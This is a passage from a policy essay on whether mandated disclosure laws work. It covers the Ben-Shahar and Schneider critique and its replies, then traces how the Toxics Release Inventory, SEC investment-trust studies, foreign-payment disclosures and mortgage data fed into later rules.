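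They checked this explanation by applying the same analysis to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent benefit. This is strong evidence that the grades did not cause the 20 per cent fall. Diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A, but that would not necessarily have improved public health.

The evidence from mining has held up better. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only made them more prominent to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

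After the change, safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the companies accepted some cost to make their mines safer. Government inspectors issue the citations, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come only from the companies' own reports.

The comparison is not perfect. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company. The disaster may have alarmed other listed companies more than private ones, regardless of what they had to report. But Christensen and colleagues found evidence that circulating the records more widely mattered, and that stock market pressure was a likely reason.

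Even if disclosure caused the whole improvement, it did so in an industry that already had binding safety rules. Inspectors issue citations when they find breaches of those rules, so without the rules and the inspectors, the companies would have had no citations to disclose.

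## The case that mandated disclosure fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosures fail far more often than they work, but they accept that some do work, so the improvement in mine safety does not refute them. They set out their argument in the 2010 paper and expanded it in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. For the paper, they found several hundred disclosure requirements in the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois, then reviewed other researchers' studies of whether such requirements work.

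Critics of mandated disclosure object to one technique, in which a law makes a specialist, such as a lender, a doctor or a software seller, give an ordinary person standard information in the hope that the person will make a better decision. To benefit, that person must notice, read, understand and use the information.

Suppose half the people who reach each of the four steps get past it. The share who use the disclosure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent. A clearer form that 90 per cent of readers understood would raise the share only to about 11 per cent, because three-quarters of people would still never read it. Real rates vary, and the results of separate surveys can't simply be multiplied, because people who read a form are probably also better than average at understanding it.

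### What happens at each step

Many people never notice disclosures. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients in one survey knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. PCpitstop.com put a clause in its software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded to it. No one claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

The best measurements of reading also come from software. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked every web page that 45,091 households visited in one month, including the sites of 66 software companies. Only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of shoppers opened the licence for at least one second. They found the same rate in the paper's 2014 version, which covered 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies. According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the few who opened the licence spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, enough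 time to read fewer than 150 of its roughly 2,000 words.

Bakos and colleagues tested a theory under which these low numbers would be harmless. If a seller can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, and enough buyers are careful, it has to offer everyone good terms or lose too many sales. In the best-known worked example of this "informed minority" theory, a third of buyers are informed, but fewer than one in 450 software shoppers opened a licence.

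Bakos and colleagues also estimated what it would cost a seller to promise maintenance and support, a term that favours buyers. The promise would cost the seller more than losing every buyer who reads the licence, and this would probably remain true even if readers were ten or a hundred times as common. The researchers don't conclude that software licences are unfair, because a seller's concern for its reputation may still restrain it.

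The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model legal principles, recommended disclosing software contracts more prominently. Marotta-Wurgler tested the proposal in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* by following 47,399 households' visits to 81 online software sellers. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), she found that prominent disclosure barely increased reading, and that people who read the terms bought the software no matter how one-sided the terms were.

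Even willing readers have trouble understanding disclosures. One study asked women of above-average literacy how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin tosses, what 1 per cent of 1,000 is, and how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Only 16 per cent answered all three correctly, and 30 per cent got none right. In another study, researchers wrote to people about how their health plans paid doctors, then telephoned them to repeat the information and quiz them on it. The participants learned a good deal, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions, even with more help than a lender or hospital is likely to give.

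People who understand a disclosure may still not act on it. Some US states required doctors to tell women with breast cancer about alternatives to mastectomy. Use of breast-conserving surgery rose by 6 to 13 per cent, but the increase lasted only three to twelve months. After a 1988 law required fuller disclosure of credit card terms, one researcher found no measurable improvement in interest rates.

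Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), who considered how advisers might respond to having to reveal a conflict of interest. An adviser might become more careful, for fear of looking corrupt. But he might also exaggerate, because he expects the client to discount what he says and feels entitled to because he has warned the client. Suppose a valuer who earns more from a high price would normally overstate a house's value by $10,000. After disclosing his interest, he overstates it by $30,000, and the buyer takes off $10,000. The buyer's estimate is then $20,000 too high, compared with $10,000 without disclosure.

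### Too much in one form, and too many forms

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems of quantity. The first, overload, occurs within a single disclosure. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and most disclosures contain more. American police warnings about the right to silence average 96 words, but one psychologist estimated that suspects can take in fewer than 75. A Minnesota health insurance guide compared 38 plans on 20 measures, for a total of 760 results, and readers found it cumbersome.

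A regulator can reduce overload by shortening the form, but if it leaves facts out, some readers will miss one they needed. Using simpler words makes the form longer, because one technical term may need several sentences of explanation. Even a guide for prostate cancer patients written at a twelve-year-old's reading level would be too hard for about half the population.

People receive many disclosures, and improving one form does little to reduce the total they have to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads every legally required disclosure he receives. He starts with the warnings on his vitamins and the sticker on his toaster, then reads a towing contract, a calorie count at lunch and the risks of a flu shot. In the evening he falls asleep over his mortgage papers. None of these disclosures is unreasonable on its own, but reading them all takes up much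 of his day.

McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 how long it would take to read the privacy policy of every website a person visits in a year. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, the average policy on 75 popular websites had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read, and the average American visited 1,462 websites a year. Reading all the policies would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor estimated the national cost of this time at about $781 billion a year, valuing an hour of leisure at a quarter of average pay and an hour at work at twice the wage. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, quotes Cranor as saying that she doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them herself.

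Because disclosures accumulate, a good mortgage form gets lost among the closing documents, which can exceed a hundred pages. In The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture where every legislature may graze its animals. No agency has the authority to remove the forms that other laws require.

### Why legislators keep adding more

Legislators often act after what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story", in which a family loses its home or a patient dies. Someone can usually point to a fact that would have helped the victim, so a law requiring its disclosure looks like a solution. Such a law costs the government almost nothing and suits both people who favour free markets and people who want to protect consumers. Companies seldom fight hard against disclosure because they prefer it to stricter regulation. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending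 Act, which requires lenders to state interest rates in a standard form, by 92 to 0. By contrast, Schneider says in Legal News' *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, "Real regulation with bite is difficult for legislators to adopt."

When a disclosure fails, legislators tend to revise it instead of trying something else. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of the book, recounts how Congress simplified the lending forms in 1980 because people found them hard to understand. Reformers made much the same complaint after the 2008 financial crisis. Legislators also require more facts to be disclosed as new problems are reported, so requirements grow and rarely shrink.

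Companies and institutions then have to work out what the law requires. After a student was murdered in her dormitory at Lehigh University, Congress passed the Clery Act, which makes about 6,600 colleges publish their crime figures. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so a robbery of five people counts once. An expert who audits the reports said she had never found a college that complied completely. The law also penalises good behaviour, because a college that encourages students to report crimes will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

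### The replies

In June 2015 The Regulatory Review published *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?*, a symposium in which five commentators replied to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book. Most accepted much of the evidence about consumers but not the conclusion that governments should abandon disclosure.

Eric Orts objected in The Regulatory Review that the book confuses disclosures the government requires with fine print that companies write to protect themselves, such as most of Apple's iTunes terms. His objection weakens some of the most striking evidence for the critique, because the software licences that Bakos and colleagues studied are also private contracts, and McDonald and Cranor studied privacy policies under a system of industry self-regulation. A short government form might attract more readers. But the studies of lending terms and medical consent, which examined disclosures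 required by law, also found poor results.

Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar's & Schneider's Book on Disclosure* summarises an essay in which Margaret Jane Radin adds that many disclosure laws exist because companies exploited their freedom to write fine print. She asks whether consumers would be on their own if governments repealed those laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had written that a disclosure that doesn't work doesn't necessarily need a replacement. If legislators took that advice, a failed disclosure law would lead to less regulation instead of stricter rules.

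Troy Paredes, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, accepts in *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure* (2015) that company filings have become too long. He would remove repetition and let investors click through from a summary to the details. But according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?* (2017), SEC officials and members of Congress also used overload as a reason to limit or cut what companies must disclose. Evidence of overload can therefore be used to argue for clearer disclosure, a stricter rule or no rule at all.

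Other critics say disclosure can work without careful readers. Bubb distinguishes information meant for deliberate reasoning from information meant to influence intuitive judgements. A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, for instance, doesn't require anyone to compare options. He thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider are largely right about information meant for deliberate reasoning, but that their main argument doesn't apply to the intuitive kind, which has other problems. He would test each disclosure instead of presuming they all fail.

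Ginger Zhe Jin, who co-wrote the original study of the Los Angeles restaurant grades, argues in The Regulatory Review that firms may improve because they fear looking bad. After Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published ratings of kidney dialysis centres, death rates fell at the poorly rated centres, although the ratings didn't affect how many patients went there. When large water utilities had to report contaminants to their customers, they reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Most households can't switch water supplier, so customer choice is an unlikely explanation. Both improvements are dynamic effects in Craswell's sense.

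### Readers who do it for a living

For later rules, the most important reply to this criticism is that the reader who matters may be an analyst, a journalist, a competitor or a regulator. Charles Howland, a lawyer at the EPA, makes part of this argument in *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad as iTunes License Agreements?* (2015). He argues that people who can't interpret reports of toxic releases can turn to campaign groups and other experts who can.

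Education alone doesn't make someone an expert reader of disclosures. Richard Posner, a respected American judge, admitted that he signed his home loan papers without reading them. Elizabeth Warren, who taught contract law at Harvard, said she couldn't understand half of her credit card agreement. As borrowers, both were lay readers with one transaction to complete and other demands on their time. By contrast, an analyst at a regulator has time set aside for reading, compares many firms' reports and can ask a colleague or the firm about a confusing figure.

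A form fails to protect borrowers if only 6 per cent of them use it, but a report can influence a rule even if only one capable person uses it. Suppose that twenty journalists, rivals and officials each have the same 6.25 per cent chance of using a report, independently. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9375²⁰, or about 72 per cent. One paid reader could also read McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 privacy policies in about six working weeks and publish ratings for everyone else.

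Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that such intermediaries are useful, but they think intermediaries replace mandated disclosure rather than depend on it. They are probably right about software licences, which any reviewer can read, but less convincing about pollution. Howland points out that companies were generally unwilling to reveal their toxic releases before the law required it, and that many had never gathered the figures even for themselves. Without those figures, outside experts could not have rated the factories.

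In their rejoinder, The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider narrow the dispute by saying that their book concerns only laws that make one party to a transaction inform the other. They say it doesn't cover emissions reports to the EPA or banks' reports to the Federal Reserve, which the government collects so that it can regulate directly. They still want governments to repeal useless disclosure laws of the first kind, partly so that legislators can't use them to avoid hard problems.

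The critique therefore applies most strongly to loan terms, consent forms and other documents that people receive just before they sign. It mostly doesn't apply to drug and device reports to regulators, or to the confidential incident reports that SB 53 requires. It also mostly doesn't apply to the Toxics Release Inventory, since neighbours aren't buying anything from the factory. Company accounts are harder to classify because they have several kinds of reader. A company discloses them to people who may buy its shares, and William O. Douglas, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, thought that ordinary investors lacked the training to understand them. But professional investors and the SEC's staff also read them.

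A badly designed report can mislead even expert readers. An official who used the Clery Act figures to decide which campuses needed stricter safety rules might choose the ones that had worked hardest to record crimes. Experts also have limited time, so the accumulation of disclosures can affect an understaffed agency much as it affects an ordinary consumer.

The political part of the critique could apply even to a report that experts read closely. Lauren Willis, who blames weak regulation more than disclosure itself, agrees in The Regulatory Review that legislators who pass a disclosure law tend to act as if they have solved the problem and move on. She calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". But to show that a disclosure law displaced a stricter one, a critic needs evidence that the stricter one could have passed. The 92 votes for Truth in Lending show how easily disclosure passes,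 but they are not evidence that the Senate would otherwise have capped interest rates.

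## Whether the Toxics Release Inventory led to the 1990 air toxics programme

In 1990, four years after passing the law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, Congress rewrote the part of the Clean Air Act that deals with toxic air pollution and ordered the EPA to control emissions of 189 pollutants. This sequence fits the view that disclosure led to stricter rules, and the Inventory's figures appear in the legislative record of the 1990 law. But members of Congress had been trying to revise the Clean Air Act for most of the 1980s, and several other events could explain why they succeeded in 1990.

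### Seven pollutants in twenty years

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set standards for each that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". By 1990 the agency had listed eight: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, radionuclides, inorganic arsenic, benzene and coke oven emissions. It had issued standards for all except the last, and those standards covered only some sources.

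Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, partly blame the legal standard. The EPA had found no risk-free level of exposure to carcinogens, so some environmental groups argued that the Act required zero emissions, which would have closed many major industries. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected this reading, but it held that the EPA must first decide, without considering cost, what protecting health required. The EPA could consider cost and feasibility only afterwards, when choosing the extra margin of safety.

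The EPA still had to decide how much cancer risk was acceptable. When it proposed benzene standards in 1988, it offered four approaches. One would have allowed the most exposed person a risk of 1 in 10,000, and another only 1 in a million. The agency typically assumed that this person stood beside the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years.

Garrett and Winner also blame a common belief that toxic emissions mainly harmed workers, whom workplace regulators already protected. They say that the first national Inventory report weakened this belief by showing how much industry was releasing across the country, and that public pressure for regulation grew.

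Lydia Wegman, an EPA air quality official, put more weight on the legal dispute. She wrote in EPA Journal in 1991 that people had known about most of the chemicals and their possible effects for some time, but disagreements and lawsuits over the Act's wording had held the agency back. In the same issue, David Durenberger, a Republican senator who helped develop the new provisions, also blamed the executive branch's hostility to environmental regulation in the early 1980s, when research on 30 of the most threatening pollutants stopped. If they are right, better emissions data would have produced few extra standards under the old law, and the Inventory could have made a large difference only by helping to persuade Congress to change that law.

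### What Congress put in its place

The 1990 amendments named the 189 pollutants in the statute, so the EPA no longer had to justify listing each one. The agency had to identify every industry category with major sources, meaning sites that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons a year of several combined. It then had to set standards for each category based on "maximum achievable control technology".

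For existing plants, a standard must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent of the category. In an industry with 50 plants, that means the best six. If those six have cut their emissions by 98, 97, 96, 95, 92 and 92 per cent, the minimum standard is a 95 per cent cut. The EPA can set it without deciding what exposure is safe, and some plants already meet it. Congress had used technology-based standards against water pollution in the 1970s and hoped to repeat their success.

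Congress postponed the question of safe exposure. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* explains that the agency must examine the remaining risk eight years after plants install the technology and decide whether the plants need further controls. Congress gave the EPA two years to issue standards for the first 40 categories and ten years to finish. If the agency missed a deadline, the officials who wrote each plant's permit had to impose equivalent limits.

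A plant that voluntarily cut its emissions by 90 per cent before the EPA proposed a standard could take six extra years to comply. Wegman gave the example of a factory that emits 100 tons a year and cuts that by 90 tons five years before its standard takes effect, which prevents 450 tons of pollution. If the standard requires a 95-ton cut, the factory exceeds it by 5 tons a year during the six-year extension, or 30 tons in total, so the net reduction is 420 tons.

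### How the figures reached Congress

The first Inventory reports covered 1987. According to a list of EPA testimony, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the data on 10 May 1989. The EPA released the national figures on 19 June.

Manufacturers had reported 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions. Texas had the largest state total, 240 million pounds, and industry reported less than 10 million pounds in only ten states. Durenberger cited an estimate that the reports covered about a fifth of all toxic air emissions, since they left out cars and many smaller businesses.

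Garrett and Winner cite the Senate environment committee's December 1989 report on the bill when they say that the Inventory had publicised the extent of emissions and increased public pressure. The House committee's report, from May 1990, compared the EPA's old list with the toxic substances that industry emitted in the greatest volume, a ranking that the Inventory made possible. Of the eight listed pollutants, only benzene was among the top 50. This comparison was probably more damaging to the old programme than the national total, because it suggested that the EPA had spent twenty years on pollutants that made up little of the volume.

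The EPA's summary of the new law cites the 2.7 billion pounds twice, once with an estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths a year and once with an estimate of about 300 to 1,500. The Inventory counted only pounds released, so it could not show which estimate was closer to the truth. The EPA wrote the summary after Congress passed the law, so it is better evidence of how officials defended the programme than of why legislators voted for it.

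Much of the Senate debate in January 1990 was about cost. President George H. W. Bush had threatened to veto the Senate bill because he thought it was too expensive, and Senate leaders spent February negotiating a cheaper version with his officials. The Senate then passed that version 89 to 11, and the House passed its own bill 401 to 21.

### Applying the four tests

The timing only narrowly allows for the Inventory to have led to the programme. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, date Bush's proposal to 12 June 1989, a week before the Inventory's national release. His bill, introduced that summer, already included technology-based standards, a list of 191 pollutants and the 10-ton and 25-ton thresholds. An index of the Congressional Record, govinfo's *Air Pollution*, lists an analysis of a separate House bill, the Air Toxics Control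 Act, on 8 June.

Officials and some senators had the Inventory data before then, so it could have influenced these proposals. Public reaction to the national release could not have prompted them, although it may have helped them survive the following year. The main ideas may also predate the data. According to the EPA, Bush built on proposals that members of Congress had made during the 1980s.

It is easier to show that legislators cited the Inventory, because the Senate committee credited it by name while the bill was still before Congress. This shows legislators found the figures useful, though they may have used them to support a programme they already wanted.

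There is much less evidence that the programme depended on the Inventory. Most of the programme's 189 pollutants were also on the Inventory's list, but Congress had taken the Inventory's original list from ones used in New Jersey and Maryland, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone chose the pollutants by looking at reported releases. The omission of ammonia is evidence against that, because Durenberger wrote that industry emitted more of it in 1987 than of any other air toxic. The Senate had adopted amendments that dealt with ammonia separately, including exemptions for farmers.

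Congress set thresholds and left the EPA to find the industries that exceeded them, rather than choosing industries by their rank in the Inventory. Inventory reports could help with that search, but only for industries that had to report. The EPA issued its first air toxics rule under the new law in September 1993. It covered dry cleaners, which did not report to the Inventory.

The Inventory was also poorly suited to setting the limits. Suppose one plant releases 20,000 pounds of a solvent while making 100 million pounds of plastic, and another releases 10,000 pounds while making 10 million. The second plant looks cleaner in the Inventory, but it releases five times as much per pound of plastic. To find the best-performing 12 per cent, the EPA needed to know each plant's output and equipment as well as its releases.

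Two smaller provisions are more closely connected to the right-to-know law. Plants that wanted the six-year extension generally had to measure their cuts from 1987, the first year of Inventory reporting. Congress may have chosen that year because the figures existed, although plants still had to prove their own reductions. The amendments also required the EPA to list at least 100 substances that could cause serious harm in an accident, starting from a list of dangerous chemicals already published under the 1986 Act. The EPA did not need the companies' release reports for this.

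The comparison test also counts against a large role for the Inventory. Durenberger wrote that the few states with air toxics programmes had together regulated 708 substances, while the EPA had regulated seven. California created its programme in 1983, four years before it passed its own law requiring plants to report toxic air emissions. Local officials could also estimate the danger without the Inventory. A 1987 study of the Los Angeles area used measured concentrations of pollutants in the air to project 222 cancer deaths a year.

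States are imperfect comparisons for Congress. A California governor did not need the votes of senators from coal and steel states, and national figures may have mattered more in a national legislature.

### What else could explain the law

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 3,000 people and injured more than 200,000. The disaster helped produce the 1986 disclosure law and was still part of the argument for the 1990 amendments, so it is a good example of a cause common to both laws.

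Durenberger described an EPA study of 29 serious chemical releases in the United States between 1982 and 1986. Based only on the toxicity and volume of the chemicals, 17 of the releases could have done more damage than Bhopal. Fewer people died mainly because of where the plants were, the weather and how the plants were operating. The 1990 amendments required companies to prepare plans for preventing accidents and created a board to investigate accidents. Bhopal explains these provisions better than the Inventory does, but it explains the limits on everyday emissions less well.

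The politics of acid rain probably explain why the programme became law in 1990. William Reilly, who ran the EPA at the time, wrote that the need to revise the Clean Air Act had been obvious for nearly a decade, but that regional and industrial disputes had deadlocked Congress. Acid rain controls threatened high-sulphur coal and the power plants that burned it. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who had spent years seeking an acid rain programme, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Bush took office the same month and proposed a bill that June. Neither change of leadership was related to toxic-release reports, and both helped a much larger bill, of which air toxics were only one part.

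Some politicians supported both disclosure and regulation. Henry Waxman's congressional office, on its page *Energy & Environment*, describes him as a primary author of the 1990 amendments and a supporter of the public's right to know about environmental hazards. A legislator like Waxman might have pressed for controls even without the Inventory.

The Inventory contributed to a stricter rule, but less than the order of the two laws suggests. Without it, Congress would probably still have revised the Clean Air Act around 1990, and would probably have included air toxics. But the House committee would have found it harder to show how much the old programme had missed, and opponents could have argued more convincingly that the problem was confined to the workplace. The Inventory may therefore have affected how many pollutants and plants the law covered.

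The Inventory may have had a more direct effect on state and local government. Bui's study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concludes that state and local officials' use of the data was the most likely way reporting led refineries to clean up. Bui corrected a weakness in earlier research and found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices around the reporting dates. Bui also thinks that people have overestimated the Inventory's effect and underestimated the effect of ordinary limits on other pollutants.

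### What the standards achieved

The EPA was slow to carry out the new law. It had until November 1992 to issue standards for 40 categories of industry, but issued the dry-cleaning rule ten months late. In 1993 *Major Titles of the 1990 Clean Air Act* reported that some parts of the Act were up to two years behind schedule.

*A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* later examined five of the most expensive rules from the first round. The researchers used Inventory reports to compare plants under each rule with plants in industries that the EPA had not yet regulated.

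| Industry | Estimated effect of the rule on toxic air emissions |
|---|---|
| Printing and publishing | A cut of 60 to more than 90 per cent for the average plant studied |
| Pulp and paper | A cut of 20 to 33 per cent, against the 60 per cent that the EPA had predicted |
| Oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture | Little or no additional cut |

The printing result is impressive because the EPA had predicted a cut of only 27 per cent for the large magazine and catalogue printers that the sample mostly represents. But fewer than a fifth of the printing plants covered by the rule had reported consistently enough to be included. Paper mills had already begun to replace chlorine bleach in response to earlier controls on dioxin in water, so part of their improvement came before the air rule and left less for it to achieve.

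The researchers had hoped to study 13 manufacturing rules but found enough data for only five. The Inventory was still their only readily accessible source of figures on toxic air emissions, so it was more useful for checking these rules than it had been for designing them. However, Hamilton (2005), in *Regulation through Revelation*, concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported reductions came from publishing the figures and how much came from regulation or changes in production.

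### Attempts to cut environmental reporting

Governments can also weaken a disclosure law after it has started to produce evidence. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to file a short Inventory form, which names a chemical but gives no quantity. Previously a plant could use the form only if its waste contained no more than 500 pounds of the chemical a year. The EPA raised the limit for most chemicals to 5,000 pounds, of which the plant could release up to 2,000 into the environment. Ten plants in one town could each release 1,900 pounds of a solvent, and none of the 19,000 pounds would appear in the published figures.

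The EPA loosened the reporting rules to reduce paperwork, and twelve states sued to restore the fuller reports. Congress reversed the change in a spending law in March 2009, and the agency went back to the 500-pound limit.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed a much larger cut to a different programme, the greenhouse gas reporting that Tomar had studied. The proposal would end reporting for most industries and suspend it until 2034 for most of the remaining oil and gas operations. The agency took public comments until early November. It argued that the Clean Air Act did not require it to collect most of the data and that the reports were not directly related to a potential regulation. Factories weren't supplying data for a particular air rule when they filed the first toxic-release reports in 1988 either, but by the end of 1989 a Senate committee was using the results to argue for one.

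## Whether securities and lending disclosures led to bans and conduct rules

American securities law has relied on disclosure since the 1930s. Many of the "blue sky" laws that states had passed from 1911 onwards let an official block a sale of shares that he thought unfair or unsound. Congress chose disclosure over this well-known approach in the Securities Act of 1933, which required a company selling shares to the public to register them with the federal government and give buyers an account of its business, finances and managers. President Roosevelt told Congress that the government should not appear to guarantee any investment. A company with poor prospects could still sell its shares if it described those prospects honestly.

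The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required listed companies to report regularly. It also banned the manipulation of share prices, so some conduct rules came with disclosure from the start. But neither this Act nor the Securities Act of 1933 let the SEC reject an investment on its merits. Stricter rules came later for investment trusts, foreign bribery and mortgage lending, and in each case someone had already collected records of the conduct.

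### The study of investment trusts

An investment trust pools people's savings and invests them in securities, much as a mutual fund does today. Salesmen in the 1920s compared trusts to savings banks and insurance companies. Healy (1940), in *Statement of Commissioner Robert E. Healy*, told a Senate subcommittee that even the research director of General Motors had thought trust shares resembled life insurance. The director paid $260,000 for shares in one trust in 1930 and recovered $20,000.

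In 1935 Congress ordered the SEC to study the trusts. Healy supervised the work, which took more than four years instead of the eighteen months Congress had allowed. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Company Regulation*, the staff collected answers to questionnaires from 700 companies and held public examinations of 250. They also showed each company a preliminary report and invited it to respond, and the companies' explanations made some of the facts look less sensational.

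Investors had put about $7 billion into the trusts and lost about $3 billion. The losses include those from the 1929 crash, so they don't measure misconduct. The SEC staff learned more from how insiders took the money. Insiders had sold worthless securities to their own trusts, borrowed from them and used them to get out of bad investments. Two witnesses testified about how they had emptied several trusts, and the SEC later learned that they had been arranging to loot others during the same examination.

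Healy concluded that "mere disclosure" was not enough for companies that held the public's savings. Some of the abuses had happened after 1933, and many trusts had never registered under either Act. The Investment Company Act of 1940 generally bars insiders from selling their own property to a fund. It also bars a fund from changing its basic investment policies without shareholders' approval.

U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the registration and regulation of investment companies* (1940) passes the citation test unusually well, since its first section bases its findings on "facts disclosed by the record and reports" of the SEC. The timing also fits, because the SEC sent Congress most of its reports before the bill. But proposals to regulate trusts predated the study. In 1928, New York's attorney general recommended putting them under the state's banking supervisor, and in 1934 a Senate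 committee called for limits on their structure.

The detailed rules probably depended on the study, because the ban on insiders' sales closely matches the abuses the staff found. However, the evidence did not determine what Congress would pass. Paul Cabot, who ran a Boston fund and had warned about abuses in 1929, said the SEC's bill would "burn down the barn to kill the rats". Industry lawyers then negotiated a compromise, which both houses passed unanimously. One of those lawyers said Congress would not have passed the law without the companies' active collaboration. The companies wanted to win back investors' trust.

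Other industries provide a rough comparison. Manufacturers also filed reports under the 1933 and 1934 Acts, but Congress ordered no similar study of them and wrote no similar code. Electricity and gas holding companies faced a long federal investigation, with Healy as chief counsel, and Congress then passed a strict law in 1935. Investigations seem to have mattered more than routine filings, although Congress may mainly investigate industries it already distrusts.

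The trust study is limited as evidence about disclosure laws because most of its information came from questionnaires, field visits and cross-examination that Congress had ordered for the study. Little came from reports that companies were already filing.

### The foreign payments

Company filings played a larger part in the law against foreign bribery. In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor charged several companies with making illegal contributions to American political campaigns. SEC staff investigated how the companies had hidden the money from shareholders and found secret funds that some had also used to pay foreign officials. The SEC's *Report on Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976) describes fourteen lawsuits. In one, the SEC alleged that the General Tire and Rubber Company had kept a fund of as much as $3.9 million, partly for such payments.

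The United States had no general ban on bribing foreign officials, but a company that hid a bribe might have misled its investors. The SEC sued companies on that basis and encouraged others to disclose any bribes voluntarily.

By May 1976, 95 companies had made disclosures, six of them because of SEC lawsuits. The others did so under what the SEC called a voluntary programme, though they were under considerable pressure. In the SEC's view, companies already had to disclose a payment if it was large or affected a large amount of business, and they might have to disclose even a small one if accounts had been falsified. A company that joined the programme had to investigate itself, report the results and open its files to enforcement staff. In return, the SEC was less likely to sue.

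SEC chairman Hills (1976) wrote to Congress that about 60 of roughly 100 companies had consulted his staff. The staff took 25 of these cases to the commissioners, who required disclosure in 14, agreed in three that the law did not require it, and declined to give a view in eight because of enforcement concerns. Most companies chose when to come forward, and some disclosed more than the law required, but few could safely assume that they had no duty to disclose.

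Because the disclosure duty existed to protect investors, it could fail to cover facts that would be useful to someone drafting a bribery law. Hills described a company with sales of more than $3 billion whose foreign subsidiaries had made about $360,000 in payments over three years. In one incident, officers with drawn pistols arrested a local plant official, and an $18,000 payment settled the matter. The SEC decided that the company did not have to disclose any of this, although the company disclosed some of it anyway. Senior managers said they had not known of the payments, and the business involved was about 0.1 per cent of the company's total.

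The reports were also hard to compare. Many companies reported "commissions" to foreign agents without making clear whether the agents had passed the money to officials. SEC staff combined the filings in one table as best they could. Fifty companies outside the lawsuits reported payments to foreign officials, and 40 disclosed that at least some managers had known of or taken part in questionable conduct. Nineteen said that stopping would have no material effect on their revenue or business, which weakened the argument that American companies had to bribe to compete.

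Congress could then choose between more disclosure and a ban. Senator William Proxmire had proposed a ban in March 1976. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* recounts that President Ford's task force preferred disclosure, because its chairman thought a criminal ban would be almost impossible to enforce and would conflict with disclosure. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Ford's disclosure bill died in committee without a vote. In December 1977 President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribes to foreign officials and requires listed companies to keep accurate books. The Act is a counterexample to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that legislators settle for disclosure, although Ford had lost the presidency by then.

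Companies had begun to report payments before Proxmire introduced his bill, but the SEC's summary came two months after it. The U.S. Senate (1977) cited that summary in its report on the legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives (1977) began its case for the law with the disclosures, writing that more than 400 companies had admitted questionable or illegal payments totalling well over $300 million. The figure at an April 1977 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance had been about 200 companies for a similar sum, so legislators were relying on an uncertain count.

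The accounting rules depended heavily on the disclosures. The SEC had found false or inadequate records in nearly every case, and in its report it asked Congress to ban false entries and lying to auditors, and to require internal controls. The ban on bribery depended less on the disclosures, because in February 1976 a Senate subcommittee had already publicised documents showing that Lockheed, an aircraft maker, had paid politicians in Japan and elsewhere. But opponents could have dismissed Lockheed as an exception, which was much harder once hundreds of companies had made disclosures.

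Most other large exporting countries did not ban foreign bribery until after an international convention in 1997. They had no comparable set of company confessions, which suggests that disclosure played a role, but they also had no scandal like Watergate, which first exposed the secret funds.

### Mortgage data and lending rules

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 was a response to redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods, often those where black people lived. It made lenders in cities publish the number and value of their home loans in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Every lender reported in the same units, so campaigners could compare lenders and neighbourhoods.

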